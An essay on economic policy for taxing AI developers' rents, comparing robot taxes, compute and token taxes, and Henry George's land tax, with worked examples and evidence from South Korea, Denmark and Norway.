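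Leaders at AI developers have called for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Six days earlier, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Pachocki later proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and refuse to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out drawbacks in the proposed measure.

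METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company would behave this way if slowing down helped everyone but put the first one to do it at a disadvantage. In that case, a slower pace is another benefit to outsiders that a neutral profit tax does nothing to promote.

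A tax that doesn't refund losses would slow some developers, but it would be poorly targeted. A start-up with no profits faces the multiplier of 0.5, so it cuts spending on both safety and capabilities. A developer inside a large, profitable group can deduct its spending immediately from the group's other income if the same tax covers both, so its multiplier stays at 1 and its spending doesn't change. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a more selective policy of identifying the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies that cross a threshold incentives to move their resources into safety research or into wider use of existing models.

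## Robot taxes

A robot tax is a charge on companies that use machines to do work that people used to do. Its supporters want it to slow automation and replace the tax revenue governments lose when wages disappear. It comes up regularly in debates about how to share the gains from AI, although it was not designed to tax AI developers' economic rents.

The simplest robot tax is a levy on each machine, set as a percentage of its price. A government can get a similar result by withdrawing or delaying a tax deduction companies get for buying machines. It can also charge the company the payroll tax once collected on the replaced worker's job. These versions differ greatly in cost. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 robot that lasts ten years and replaces one worker paid $50,000 a year. The company pays corporate tax at 21% and requires a 10% return.

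| Form of the tax | Cost to the buyer in today's money |
|---|---|
| Levy of 5% of the price | $5,000 |
| Deduction spread over ten years instead of taken at once | $6,800 |
| American payroll tax on the worker's wage, $7,650 a year for ten years | $52,000 |

Every version of a robot tax needs a legal definition of a robot. The Tax Policy Center's *Would Bill Gates’s proposed robot tax help workers?* gives the example of washing machines, which put many launderers out of work but also helped millions of women take paid jobs. If the tax were also based on displaced workers, a new company that used AI from its first day would owe nothing because it had never displaced anyone, while an older competitor that switched from people to AI would pay.

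### Gates's proposal, 2017 and 2026

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the idea famous in February 2017. He told Quartz that taxing companies' use of robots could slow automation for a while and pay for jobs such as caring for the elderly (Delaney, 2017). His example was a factory worker who produces $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. If a robot takes over, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017). Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's governing board, read the interview and began working on a robot tax for the city, according to Fortune (2017).

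Economists were mostly unimpressed. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the plan "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that taxing robots would reduce hiring and wage growth where the robots help workers produce more.

Gates returned to the proposal on 26 August 2026 in an essay on AI, whose argument Pringle (2026) sets out in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens to deter businesses*. Gates argues that the tax system pushes employers towards machines, because they pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually write off a robot as soon as they buy it. He now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots, but exempt uses such as cheaper medicine and education. He accepts that the tax would cause "a little inefficiency" but thinks keeping people in work is worth it. He would also reserve some jobs for humans, either permanently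 or until the people who now do them retire (Axios, *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026).

Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, disagreed with the tax on robots and tokens, though Fortune (2026) reports that he is "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich. Unlike a tax on his own wealth, a robot tax would reduce demand for NVIDIA's chips.

Gates's point about write-offs is weaker than it sounds, because employers deduct wages immediately too. An immediate write-off only gives robots the same treatment as wages under the corporate tax. It is also one of the conditions for a neutral tax, and removing it would tax the normal return on robots. Machines' tax advantage comes from payroll and income taxes on wages, and from extra breaks such as deducting loan interest on top of the write-off.

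### American taxes on workers and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of that advantage. In a later brief, which Brown summarises for MIT, they put the average tax rate on labour at 25% over the last few decades. The rate on capital, meaning equipment, software and buildings, fell from about 15% in the 1990s to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings gives a higher figure for labour, above 28.5%.

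The gap can lead to wasteful automation. In a simplified example, taxes make up 25% of what an employer spends on a worker and 5% of what it spends on a machine. A worker who wants $39,000 after tax costs the employer $52,000. A machine whose owner needs $45,600 after tax costs $48,000. The employer chooses the machine, although it uses $6,600 more of society's resources.

Acemoglu and his co-authors calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of labour and capital taxes would raise employment by 4.02%. They therefore prefer to bring the two rates closer together, and support a separate automation tax only if a full reform isn't possible. Smaller reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. An automation tax would then help further, because the last tasks that companies automate save little money but still displace workers.

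These results depend on how strongly investors react to tax. Economists usually favour light taxes on capital because they expect heavy ones to drive investment away. According to BloombergQuint, the three economists reply that capital and labour are about equally sensitive to tax. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposes the idea, objects that they leave out what workers produce after a machine takes over their tasks. When a supermarket installs self-checkout machines, for example, its cashiers can do other work.

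A newer argument for an automation tax concerns consumer spending. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but those people then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas that makes this case. The argument is for discouraging layoffs, whether or not anyone is earning a rent.

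### Why economists usually leave inputs untaxed

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that even a government that must rely on taxes that distort people's choices should not tax the goods companies use to make other goods. This result counts against any robot tax. Suppose a robot can do a job for $40,000 a year, and the worker who does it now could produce $45,000 worth of goods elsewhere. A 15% tax raises the robot's cost to $46,000, so the company keeps the worker, and society loses $5,000 of output every year. If the government left the robot untaxed and taxed people's incomes or spending instead, it would have more to give to those who lost out.

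The proof assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of labour. Real income taxes don't distinguish between kinds of labour. A welder and a designer who each earn $50,000 pay the same tax, even if robots are pushing down the welder's wages and raising the designer's. The income tax therefore can't redistribute between them, but a robot tax can, by changing what the two jobs pay before tax.

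Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model this exception. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it is too generous to low earners, non-routine workers can cut their hours until they earn as little as routine workers and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less tempting, so the government can give routine workers more.

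The gain is temporary, because workers in the model choose their occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. The tax helps older routine workers who are already stuck. Helping future routine workers as generously would encourage young people to enter jobs that robots are taking over. In a December 2020 version of the paper, the best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then drops to zero as the last of the older workers retire. A government would find this plan hard to keep to, because every decade will bring a new group of stuck workers it would like to help. Gates's argument about revenue also fails in the model, because automation raises output and total tax receipts, leaving no lost revenue to replace.

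*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) derives a formula for the best robot tax without modelling how robots and workers combine. The formula depends mainly on how much robots have changed wages at different levels of income, which economists can measure. With American data, it gives a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. An April 2022 draft gave 3.78% to 6.42%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Both ranges are low because income taxes can do most of the redistribution, and the measured effect of robots on wages is too small to justify much waste in production. In a simple version of the model, the best tax even falls as robots become cheaper, although inequality rises.

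The payroll-tax version in the table amounts to 52% of the robot's price, about eight times the highest rate in any version of these models. Gates could answer that the models leave out the value of work to people beyond their wages, but that value would have to be very large to justify a 52% tax.

It is also unclear how far the models apply to AI. Guerreiro and his co-authors define robots as anything that replaces routine workers and helps other workers. If AI mainly replaces well-paid programmers and lawyers, it may narrow the wage gap, which would remove their reason for taxing robots.

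### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In August 2017 South Korea's government announced a cut in a tax credit for companies that bought automated equipment. Yoon (2017) reported the plan in the Korea Times article *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, and people have since often called the cut the world's first robot tax. In 2018 the credit stayed at 7% of the purchase price for small companies but fell from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones and from 3% to 1% for large ones.

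A $100,000 robot therefore cost a large company $2,000 more than before, but the state still contributed $1,000. The credit also covered computers, business software and machines for making chips. The government mainly wanted to reduce tax breaks for big companies, and slowing automation was at most a minor aim.

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, compared industries and companies affected by the cut with those that were not. After the cut, annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30% relative to those in Japanese industries, though a second statistical method gave a less certain result. Affected companies reduced investment by almost 3% of total assets compared with similar small companies. A revised version of the paper appears in Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*.

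The effect on jobs is less clear. The 2025 version reported that affected companies took on more workers, but in the revised version the average change is too small to distinguish from zero. Companies with easy access to finance increased their staff by about 4%, but their wage bills hardly changed, which suggests that the new jobs were poorly paid. Companies short of finance cut investment by around 5% of assets and did not add staff. In a separate evaluation, which Braun summarises, Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) found 3.8% more jobs and lower earnings per worker at companies with revenue between 50bn and 200bn won.

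A 30% fall is a very large response to a price rise of about 2%, and the change in the credit probably did not cause all of it. The same government also cut research credits for large companies and raised several other taxes. Installations began to fall in 2017, before the change took effect.

The revised study also reports higher sales and profits at the companies with easy finance, and concludes that the old credit had encouraged them to buy too many robots. This may be true, but the study had no data on robot purchases by individual companies, and total investment at these companies did not change. The direction of the main result is easier to believe, partly because the opposite policy had the opposite effect in Japan, where firms eligible for a tax credit on new equipment bought more robots (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024, *Robots on Sale*).

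### Why most AI rent escapes the tax

Factories, warehouses, banks and other users of machines pay a robot tax, and many of them earn only a normal return. If a warehouse operator's machines last a year and return exactly the 10% its investors require, a 3.7% levy cuts the return to 6.1%, so the operator doesn't buy them and the state collects nothing.

A robot tax charged to customers reduces a developer's receipts only if they buy less or insist on lower prices. Suppose customers have to pay a 10% tax on top of the price of AI that replaces workers, and would go back to hiring people if their total cost rose at all. The developer has to absorb the whole tax, so its receipts fall by one-eleventh. The good project in the running example now earns $90.9bn if it succeeds, and its expected rent falls by a fifth, from $9bn to $7.2bn. The break-even project earns $50bn if it succeeds, instead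 of $55bn. Its expected receipts are then $10bn, less than the $11bn investors require, so nobody funds it.

If competition has pushed developers' prices close to the cost of running the models, they cannot cut prices further, so customers pay the tax. While chips remain scarce, lower demand for AI might reduce the price of chips, and some of the tax would then come out of NVIDIA's rent. But a tax in one country on one kind of use would do little to ease a worldwide shortage, since the chips could go to other customers.

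A tax limited to industrial robots would hardly apply to AI. The international standard that Braun cites defines a robot as a programmable mechanical device with at least three axes of movement, which excludes software. The tax would also raise little money. Asian companies installed 380,078 industrial robots in 2021. At $22,000 each, the average price of Korean-made robots a few years earlier, a 3.7% levy on all of them would have raised about $310m, or 1/250 of NVIDIA's operating income in its latest quarter.

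The low robot tax rates that economists recommend don't show how heavily governments should tax AI rents, because both models leave rents out. In these models, robot makers face full competition and only cover their costs. Costinot and Werning note that if the first owners of robots enjoyed windfall gains, the best policy might be to tax away nearly all of that initial wealth.

### Lower demand and the developer's budgets

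A robot tax reduces a developer's earnings but not its research costs. In the multiplier (1 − f)/(1 − n), n is zero because the state bears none of the developer's costs, and f is the share of future receipts that the developer loses. With the 10% tax and customers who refuse to pay more, f is one-eleventh and the multiplier is 0.91. The testing that returned $1.50 per dollar now returns $1.36, so the developer still does it, but drops work that was barely worthwhile before the tax.

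The running example leaves out the cost of serving customers. If that cost took half of the original price, losing one-eleventh of the price would remove 18% of the margin, and the return on testing would fall to $1.23. A charge of 52% of the price, like the payroll-tax version, would cut the return from $1.50 to $0.99 even with no serving costs, so the developer would cancel the testing.

A tax on everything a developer sells applies the same multiplier to capabilities spending as to safety spending. A tax only on AI that replaces workers would lower the return on building autonomous agents but not on building tools that assist people. Developers might then build more of these tools, and the people using them can catch some of the model's mistakes. But the tax would also reduce the reward for making agents reliable enough to work alone, which is some of the most profitable safety work. It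 would not specifically address dangerous abilities unrelated to replacing workers, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

None of the Korean or Japanese studies examines research budgets or safety spending at the companies that make robots. South Korea's reform also cut a credit for workplace safety equipment by two percentage points, but Braun and her colleagues could not observe how much companies spent on that equipment. They found that companies short of finance cut investment most, which suggests that a loss-making developer might cut research more than a rich one. But those companies lost a payment from the state, whereas a developer would lose sales and could respond by spending more on capabilities to win customers back.

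## Taxes on compute and on AI output

Two other proposed taxes would fall more directly on AI developers than a robot tax would. A compute tax applies to the computing power used for AI models. A token tax applies to the input and output of models when customers use them, measured in tokens, which are small units of text or other data.

### Measuring compute and tokens

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* distinguishes between taxing the stock of chips and data centres and taxing the flow of computing. To tax the flow, a government could count hours of chip time, electricity, or FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips carry out. A tax on hours would charge an old chip as much as a new one that does several times the work. A tax on electricity would favour new chips, which do more with each unit of power.

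The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. One model may divide a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 25. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill, with different rates for different families of models. At a 10% rate, a developer that sells $1 of tokens owes 10 cents.

The company that pays the tax office may not bear the cost of the tax. Faivre and Cen give the example of a data centre operator that collects the tax from its users and hands it to the government. If the operator's price before tax stays the same, the users bear the whole tax.

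Who bears a compute tax depends largely on how scarce chips are. Suppose developers will pay at most $6bn for a year's use of a group of data centres, and nobody can supply more chips. Under a 10% tax, the owners can charge only $5.45bn before tax. The state receives $0.55bn and the developers still pay $6bn, so the tax comes out of the owners' income, and perhaps out of the chip maker's when the owners next buy chips. Once chip makers can expand production, however, lower prices lead them to make fewer chips than they otherwise would. The price of computing then recovers, and developers and their customers bear most of the tax.

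### The token tax in Congress

On 6 August 2026 Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, three Democrats in the US House of Representatives, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise if unemployment went higher. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, the bill measures unemployment by U-4, an official rate that also counts people who have given up looking for work.

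Despite its name, the token tax would mostly be a tax on revenue. For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, 3% of revenue is always more than 2% of the tokens' value. The token calculation could matter for a company with many free users. If it processed tokens worth $10bn but had revenue of $5bn, it would owe $200m instead of $150m. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, which would include free ones, but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. At their latest quarterly revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would together owe about $3.2bn a year if all their sales counted.

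All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for jobs such as building houses and caring for children. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. The sponsors do not list AI safety among the uses.

Tying the tax rate to unemployment suits a jobs programme, which needs more money when more people are out of work. But unemployment is a poor measure of rent, because it rises in ordinary recessions, when developers' sales may be falling, and because developers could earn large rents while almost everyone has a job.

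Senator Ron Wyden proposes less generous tax treatment for data centres and a new excise tax on them, while Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax on AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from Vanderbilt University, sorts the options into six groups. Ramzanali also publicly backed Casar's bill.

| Group | Examples | Who pays |
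|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Property, electricity and cloud computing taxes | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers |
| Chips | Equipment tax, tariff or export fee | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters |
| Data | Tax on data or on data brokers | Model makers, platforms, brokers |
| AI companies and products | Revenue, token and windfall profits taxes | AI companies and business users |
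| Automation | Robot tax, layoff tax | Employers |
| General reforms | Value-added tax, higher corporate tax | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs |

Governments could also make compute more expensive by ending existing tax breaks. Many data centres are exempt from sales taxes on their equipment. Ramzanali counts $75bn in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, though these cover all of the companies' business, not only AI.

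Brookings published Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur's survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence*, in October 2026. An earlier article by Patel and Tracy Gordon lists the main alternatives as taxes on computing power, energy and windfall profits. Patel and Gordon point out that an AI tax cannot both slow AI down and raise much money, because it collects less when people use less AI. The base of a compute tax also shrinks as developers learn to train models with less computing.

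### Capital or consumption

Korinek and Lockwood classify compute as reproducible capital, meaning people will build more of it if the return is good enough. A compute tax therefore discourages investment, which is economists' usual objection to taxing the inputs to production. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and would reserve it mainly for Stage 2, when AI systems themselves own the chips. PYMNTS reports that Pascual Restrepo, one of the economists who measured how much the American tax system favours machines, objects that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

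They classify a token tax on final users as a consumption tax, which governments could collect through existing value-added or sales taxes. It suits Stage 1 only if business customers are exempt, because then it doesn't tax the chips or software that businesses use to produce other things. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells the result to a consumer. A 10% tax on the final sale raises $20. If the first sale is taxed too, the software company pays $110 for the tokens and charges $210 before tax, and the consumer pays another $21 in tax. The total tax on the same product is then $31.

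This advice conflicts with the purpose of the House bill. Its sponsors want to offset the tax advantage that a company gains when it replaces a worker with AI, so exempting business customers would leave out the uses of AI that worry the sponsors most. Irwin and his co-authors face the same conflict, because they present the token tax as a kind of robot tax that makes companies less inclined to replace people, yet they would exempt sales to businesses.

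In Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka's model (*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, 2026), a government should start taxing AI used in production when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual work. This may happen once AI can replace them in enough tasks. As in the robot tax models, the reason for the tax is its effect on workers, not the presence of rent.

### Auditing token sales

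Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would be unusually easy to enforce. Cloud companies already record how much computing each client uses, and whether the client is training a model or running one. Under the proposal, they would also count tokens and report the total to the government. If the count failed, the tax office would use an average for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had produced its output.

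The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet made the first two steps work, so for now every audit would need the third step. A developer can divide the same text into tokens in several ways, or secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees.

Much of this machinery seems unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because a tax office can check invoices and bank records, as it does for other sales taxes. It needs token counts only where the AI has no separate price, such as a free chatbot or an assistant included in an office software subscription.

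Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs partly because a token tax should raise steadier revenue. If a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a FLOP tax collects half as much, while a fixed charge per token collects the same. They propose a percentage tax, though, and its revenue would fall if competition forced the developer to pass the saving on to customers. A fixed charge would avoid that problem but would soon become absurdly high relative to the price of tokens. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, say that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. After one such fall, a charge that began at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price.

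A token tax is hard to avoid by moving servers, because it depends on where the customer is. Countries without their own AI developers could collect it too, which Irwin and colleagues count as a major advantage. A company can avoid it more easily by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and running it on its own machines, because no tokens are sold and no cloud company keeps a record. The House bill would charge the company that runs the model, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, so the tax office would have to show why the company installed it. Customers might also avoid the tax by buying from a foreign developer that ignores it.

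### What the taxes take from the two projects

Suppose the developer in the running example cannot pass any of the tax on. With a 5% tax on receipts, the break-even project keeps $52.25bn of its $55bn when it succeeds. Allowing for the chance of failure, the average is $10.45bn, worth $9.5bn today, so investors who put in $10bn are $0.5bn short. A 10% tax on the project's $6bn of compute adds $0.6bn to this year's spending and leaves them $0.6bn short. Either way, nobody funds the project and the state collects nothing. Even the House bill's 3% tax on revenue would leave investors $0.3bn short.

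| Expected rent, $bn in next year's money | Good project | Break-even project |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 9.00 | 0 |
| 5% tax on receipts | 8.00 | −0.55 |
| 10% tax on compute | 8.34 | −0.66 |

Neither tax distinguishes between the two projects, because a receipts tax leaves out the developer's spending and a compute tax leaves out its earnings. The receipts tax also takes only 11% of the good project's rent, and the compute tax only 7%. To collect as much from that project as the 78% cash-flow tax does, a government would have to charge about 35% of receipts or 106% of the cost of compute. Rates this high would stop many projects that would earn some rent.

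The developer also owes the compute tax whether or not the model succeeds, so four times in five it pays $0.6bn and earns nothing. The tax gives it a reason to use fewer chips and more researchers, even where chips would do the job at a lower cost to society.

### Dearer compute and safety

A higher price for compute could make AI safer or more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this by modeling a race in which each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody wins and every developer suffers a loss.

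Performance is p = BX^β, where X is the compute that a developer spends on it. Safety is s = AY^αp^(−θ), where Y is the compute spent on safety. Safety is measured as the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

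Substituting the first equation into the second shows that s is proportional to Y^αX^(−θβ). If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α−θβ). The odds get worse when θ > α/β, because the extra performance then adds more risk than the extra safety spending removes. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if this same condition holds.

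Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%, and a higher price makes the developer halve both kinds of spending. The chance then rises to 91.5% if θ is 1.5 and falls to 88.3% if θ is 0.5. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute, but the condition is the same. The paper checks this numerically for many combinations of values but does not prove it.

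Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The evidence that safety improves with compute in this regular way comes from a few language model benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. The model also assumes that the number of developers and the size of the prize are fixed, but a real tax might drive some developers out, and better models usually earn more.

The same model covers a tax on receipts. If the state takes 5% of the prize, developers choose as they would if the price of compute and their loss from a disaster had both risen by 5.3% (1/0.95 ≈ 1.053). Whether the higher compute price helps or harms safety depends on the same condition as before. The larger loss should make developers more careful, because the state takes part of the prize but bears none of the loss.

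A national compute tax would raise the price of compute for domestic developers but not for their foreign rivals. In the model, giving one developer a small price advantage can reduce safety, because the others cut corners to catch up. A very large advantage has the opposite effect, because the favoured developer no longer has to hurry. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. The "safety tax" in its title is performance given up for safety, not a payment to the state. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

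A modest compute tax might not slow progress much either. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the supply of compute doubles every six months. A developer that used 10% less compute for capabilities research would take about 18 days longer to make 18 months of progress.

### Exempting safety research

Safety researchers also need chips to run a model thousands of times to see whether someone can trick it into dangerous behaviour, to train experimental copies to test a safeguard, and to use one model to monitor another. The $0.6bn tax bill in the running example excludes any compute in the $1bn safety budget. If half of that budget pays for compute, a tax without an exemption adds $50m. Testing that uses only compute and returned $1.50 per dollar before the tax would return $1.36, while safety work that needs only staff would cost the same.

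A token tax on sales largely avoids this problem, because a developer doesn't sell tokens to its own safety team. University researchers and outside testers do buy tokens, so they would need an exemption. According to PRIA's summary, the House bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The difference between the two taxes is large at Anthropic. By Gan's reading of the company's accounts, at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending goes to serving paying customers. A compute tax would fall mainly on the rest, which includes research of both kinds.

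To exempt safety compute, a tax office would have to know what each chip was doing and why. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the same chips may serve customers in the morning and run a safety experiment at night. Gan cites work showing that cloud companies can tell whether a client is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Neither method reveals what the work is for, and a single training run may teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better.

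The law would therefore need a definition of safety research, which is hard to write because so much of that work also improves the product. Auditors would need access to the developer's code, experiment records and results. Developers would have good reason to stretch the definition, since relabelling $1bn of compute would save $100m at a 10% rate. Even a strong audit might miss such relabelling, given the margin of error that Dean and Larsen expect.

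Even a perfectly enforced exemption might achieve little at that rate. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute. If the exemption led the developer to use 10% more compute for safety, its safety learning would be only about 2.4% faster. These assumptions are not measurements, but they suggest that the exemption would mostly save safety teams money.

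The government could instead tax all compute and spend the money on safety. At the end of a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. In the running example, the 10% tax would raise $600m from one developer, equal to 60% of its safety budget. Officials would still have to decide what counts as safety research, but only for the projects that applied for money.

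## Henry George's land tax applied to AI

Unlike a compute tax, which can lead chip makers to produce fewer chips, a land tax cannot reduce the supply of land. The best-known case for taxing land is Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George, a self-taught American economist and journalist, had watched land prices soar in San Francisco while workers were still building the first transcontinental railway. Landowners near the route grew rich from other people's work on the railway.

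George argued that nobody made the land, and that a plot gets its value from the community around it. A field becomes valuable when a city grows beside it, even if its owner does nothing. He wanted the state to take nearly all the rent of land and abolish every other tax. The tax would apply only to a plot's unimproved value, meaning what it would be worth without its buildings, so an owner who built more would owe no more. Owners would keep their titles and a small percentage of the rent.

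George illustrated the point with a story from Egypt. When its ruler taxed date palms, farmers cut their trees down, but a tax twice as heavy on the land had no such effect.

### Who bears a land tax

Landowners can't pass the tax on to their tenants. Lars Doucet, a writer and Georgist (a follower of George), explains why with an example in a podcast interview, Patel's *Lars Doucet — Progress, poverty, Georgism, & why rent is too damn high*. Suppose a landlord's field yields 100 units of wealth a year. If an equally good field nearby is free to use, nobody will pay the landlord anything. If the best free field yields only 10, the landlord can charge 90. Now suppose the state takes 80 of the 90. The tax doesn't change what either field yields, so tenants will still pay 90 and no more. A landlord who left the field empty would still owe the tax but have no rent to pay it from.

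The tax also lowers the price of land. Suppose a plot earns rent R each year, buyers require a return r, and the tax is a fraction τ of the plot's price P. After tax, the buyer keeps R − τP, which must equal rP, so P = R/(r + τ). Doucet, in *Does Georgism Work?*, gives the example of a plot that costs $10,000 and leases for $500 a year, a 5% return. If the state taxes it at 5% of its price, the price falls to $5,000 and the tax raises $250, half the rent. Whoever owns the plot when the tax is announced loses $5,000. Later owners pay the tax every year, but they bought the plot for $5,000 less. To take the 85% of rent that Doucet says most Georgists favour, the state would have to tax the rental value directly or raise τ to about 28%.

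Denmark has taxed land values since 1926. In 2007, the government merged 237 municipalities into larger ones, each of which needed a single land tax rate. The rate rose in 139 areas and fell in 105 for reasons that had little to do with local house prices, which made the reform close to an experiment.

Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, analysed about 211,000 sales of family homes between 2001 and 2008. By 2007, an extra yearly tax equal to 0.1% of a home's price had reduced that price by about 4.3%. For a home worth 1m kroner, that means paying 1,000 kroner more tax a year and a price 42,600 kroner lower. At an interest rate of 2.3%, the lower price saves the buyer about as much in interest each year as the extra tax costs. So whoever owned the home when the tax changed bore the full cost of the increase, as the theory predicts.

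However, Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes in neighbouring areas, following prices until 2019. They could reproduce the earlier result with a method closer to the one used there, but the effect disappeared once they excluded holiday homes and controlled for how many each area had. Their estimates rule out a full price adjustment unless buyers discount future taxes at 8% a year or more, well above most estimates for housing. They suggest that landlords may have passed the tax on to tenants, which Danish rent controls allow. That can't be the whole explanation, because prices didn't respond for single-family homes either, most of which are owner-occupied.

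The later study is more convincing on prices because it follows the same homes for longer and explains why the earlier study reached a different answer. It casts doubt on the claim that today's owner bears the whole cost of the tax. The evidence better supports the claim that a land tax does not harm production. Over nine years, a tax increase of one percentage point changed the total amount of housing by no more than about 1%. Companies that buy land for data centres probably calculate future taxes more carefully than families do, so the price of their sites may fall by more than Danish house prices did.

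### From waterfalls to oil in Norway

Norway's finance minister traced the country's taxes on natural resources to George in *Henry George Lecture at St. Johns University* (Vedum, 2024). A Norwegian translation of *Progress and Poverty* appeared within a few years of the original, and admirers founded Henry George clubs. Investors were then buying up waterfalls to power heavy industry, and by 1906 foreigners owned three-quarters of those in industrial use. Politicians influenced by George, such as Johan Castberg, asked whether everyone could benefit from the waterfalls. After a long fight, Norway brought them under national control.

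When companies found oil in 1969, Norway's parliament applied the same principle, and a special petroleum tax followed in 1975. Parliament did not tax hydropower's resource rent until 1997, and the total tax rate on hydropower profits is now 67%. Fish farms, which use public fjords, have paid a 25% resource rent tax since 2023, and onshore wind farms have paid one since 2024.

Vedum had just been through a bitter political fight over the fish-farming tax, so he had reason to present it as part of a long tradition. Norway's method also differs from George's in that it taxes the profit from using a resource, so nobody has to estimate what the bare waterfall or seabed is worth.

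### What in AI might count as land

For Georgists, "land" means everything valuable that people did not produce. Doucet includes radio spectrum, water and mineral rights, and satellite orbits. To tax such an asset the way George proposed, a government must know that the tax won't reduce the supply and be able to value the asset separately from whatever people have added to it.

Land for data centres seems the obvious thing to tax. The total amount of land is fixed, but the supply of good sites is less so, because a new power line or fibre cable can make farmland suitable. Sites are also hard to value. In a city, assessors can look at sales of vacant plots. Doucet compared an empty lot in San Francisco with the townhouse next door and concluded that land made up about three-quarters of the townhouse's price. A large data centre may have no comparable plot near it. The usual alternative is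 to subtract the depreciated cost of the buildings from the value of the whole property. But if a data centre is worth $10bn, including $200m of land, a 5% error in valuing everything else comes to $490m, more than twice the value of the land. The methods disagree even for ordinary property, and the estimates Doucet collected for the value of all American land in 2020 range from $19tn to $65tn. The price the developer paid for the plot is probably the best evidence, at least in the first few years.

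Much of a data centre site's value may come from its grid connection. Spare capacity on existing lines is fixed until new ones are built, which can take years. Where a utility grants connections in order of application, early applicants get something valuable for little more than the application fee. An auction would show what a place in the queue is worth, and the state could then tax that value but not the return on building new lines. If it taxed both, investors would have less reason to pay for new lines.

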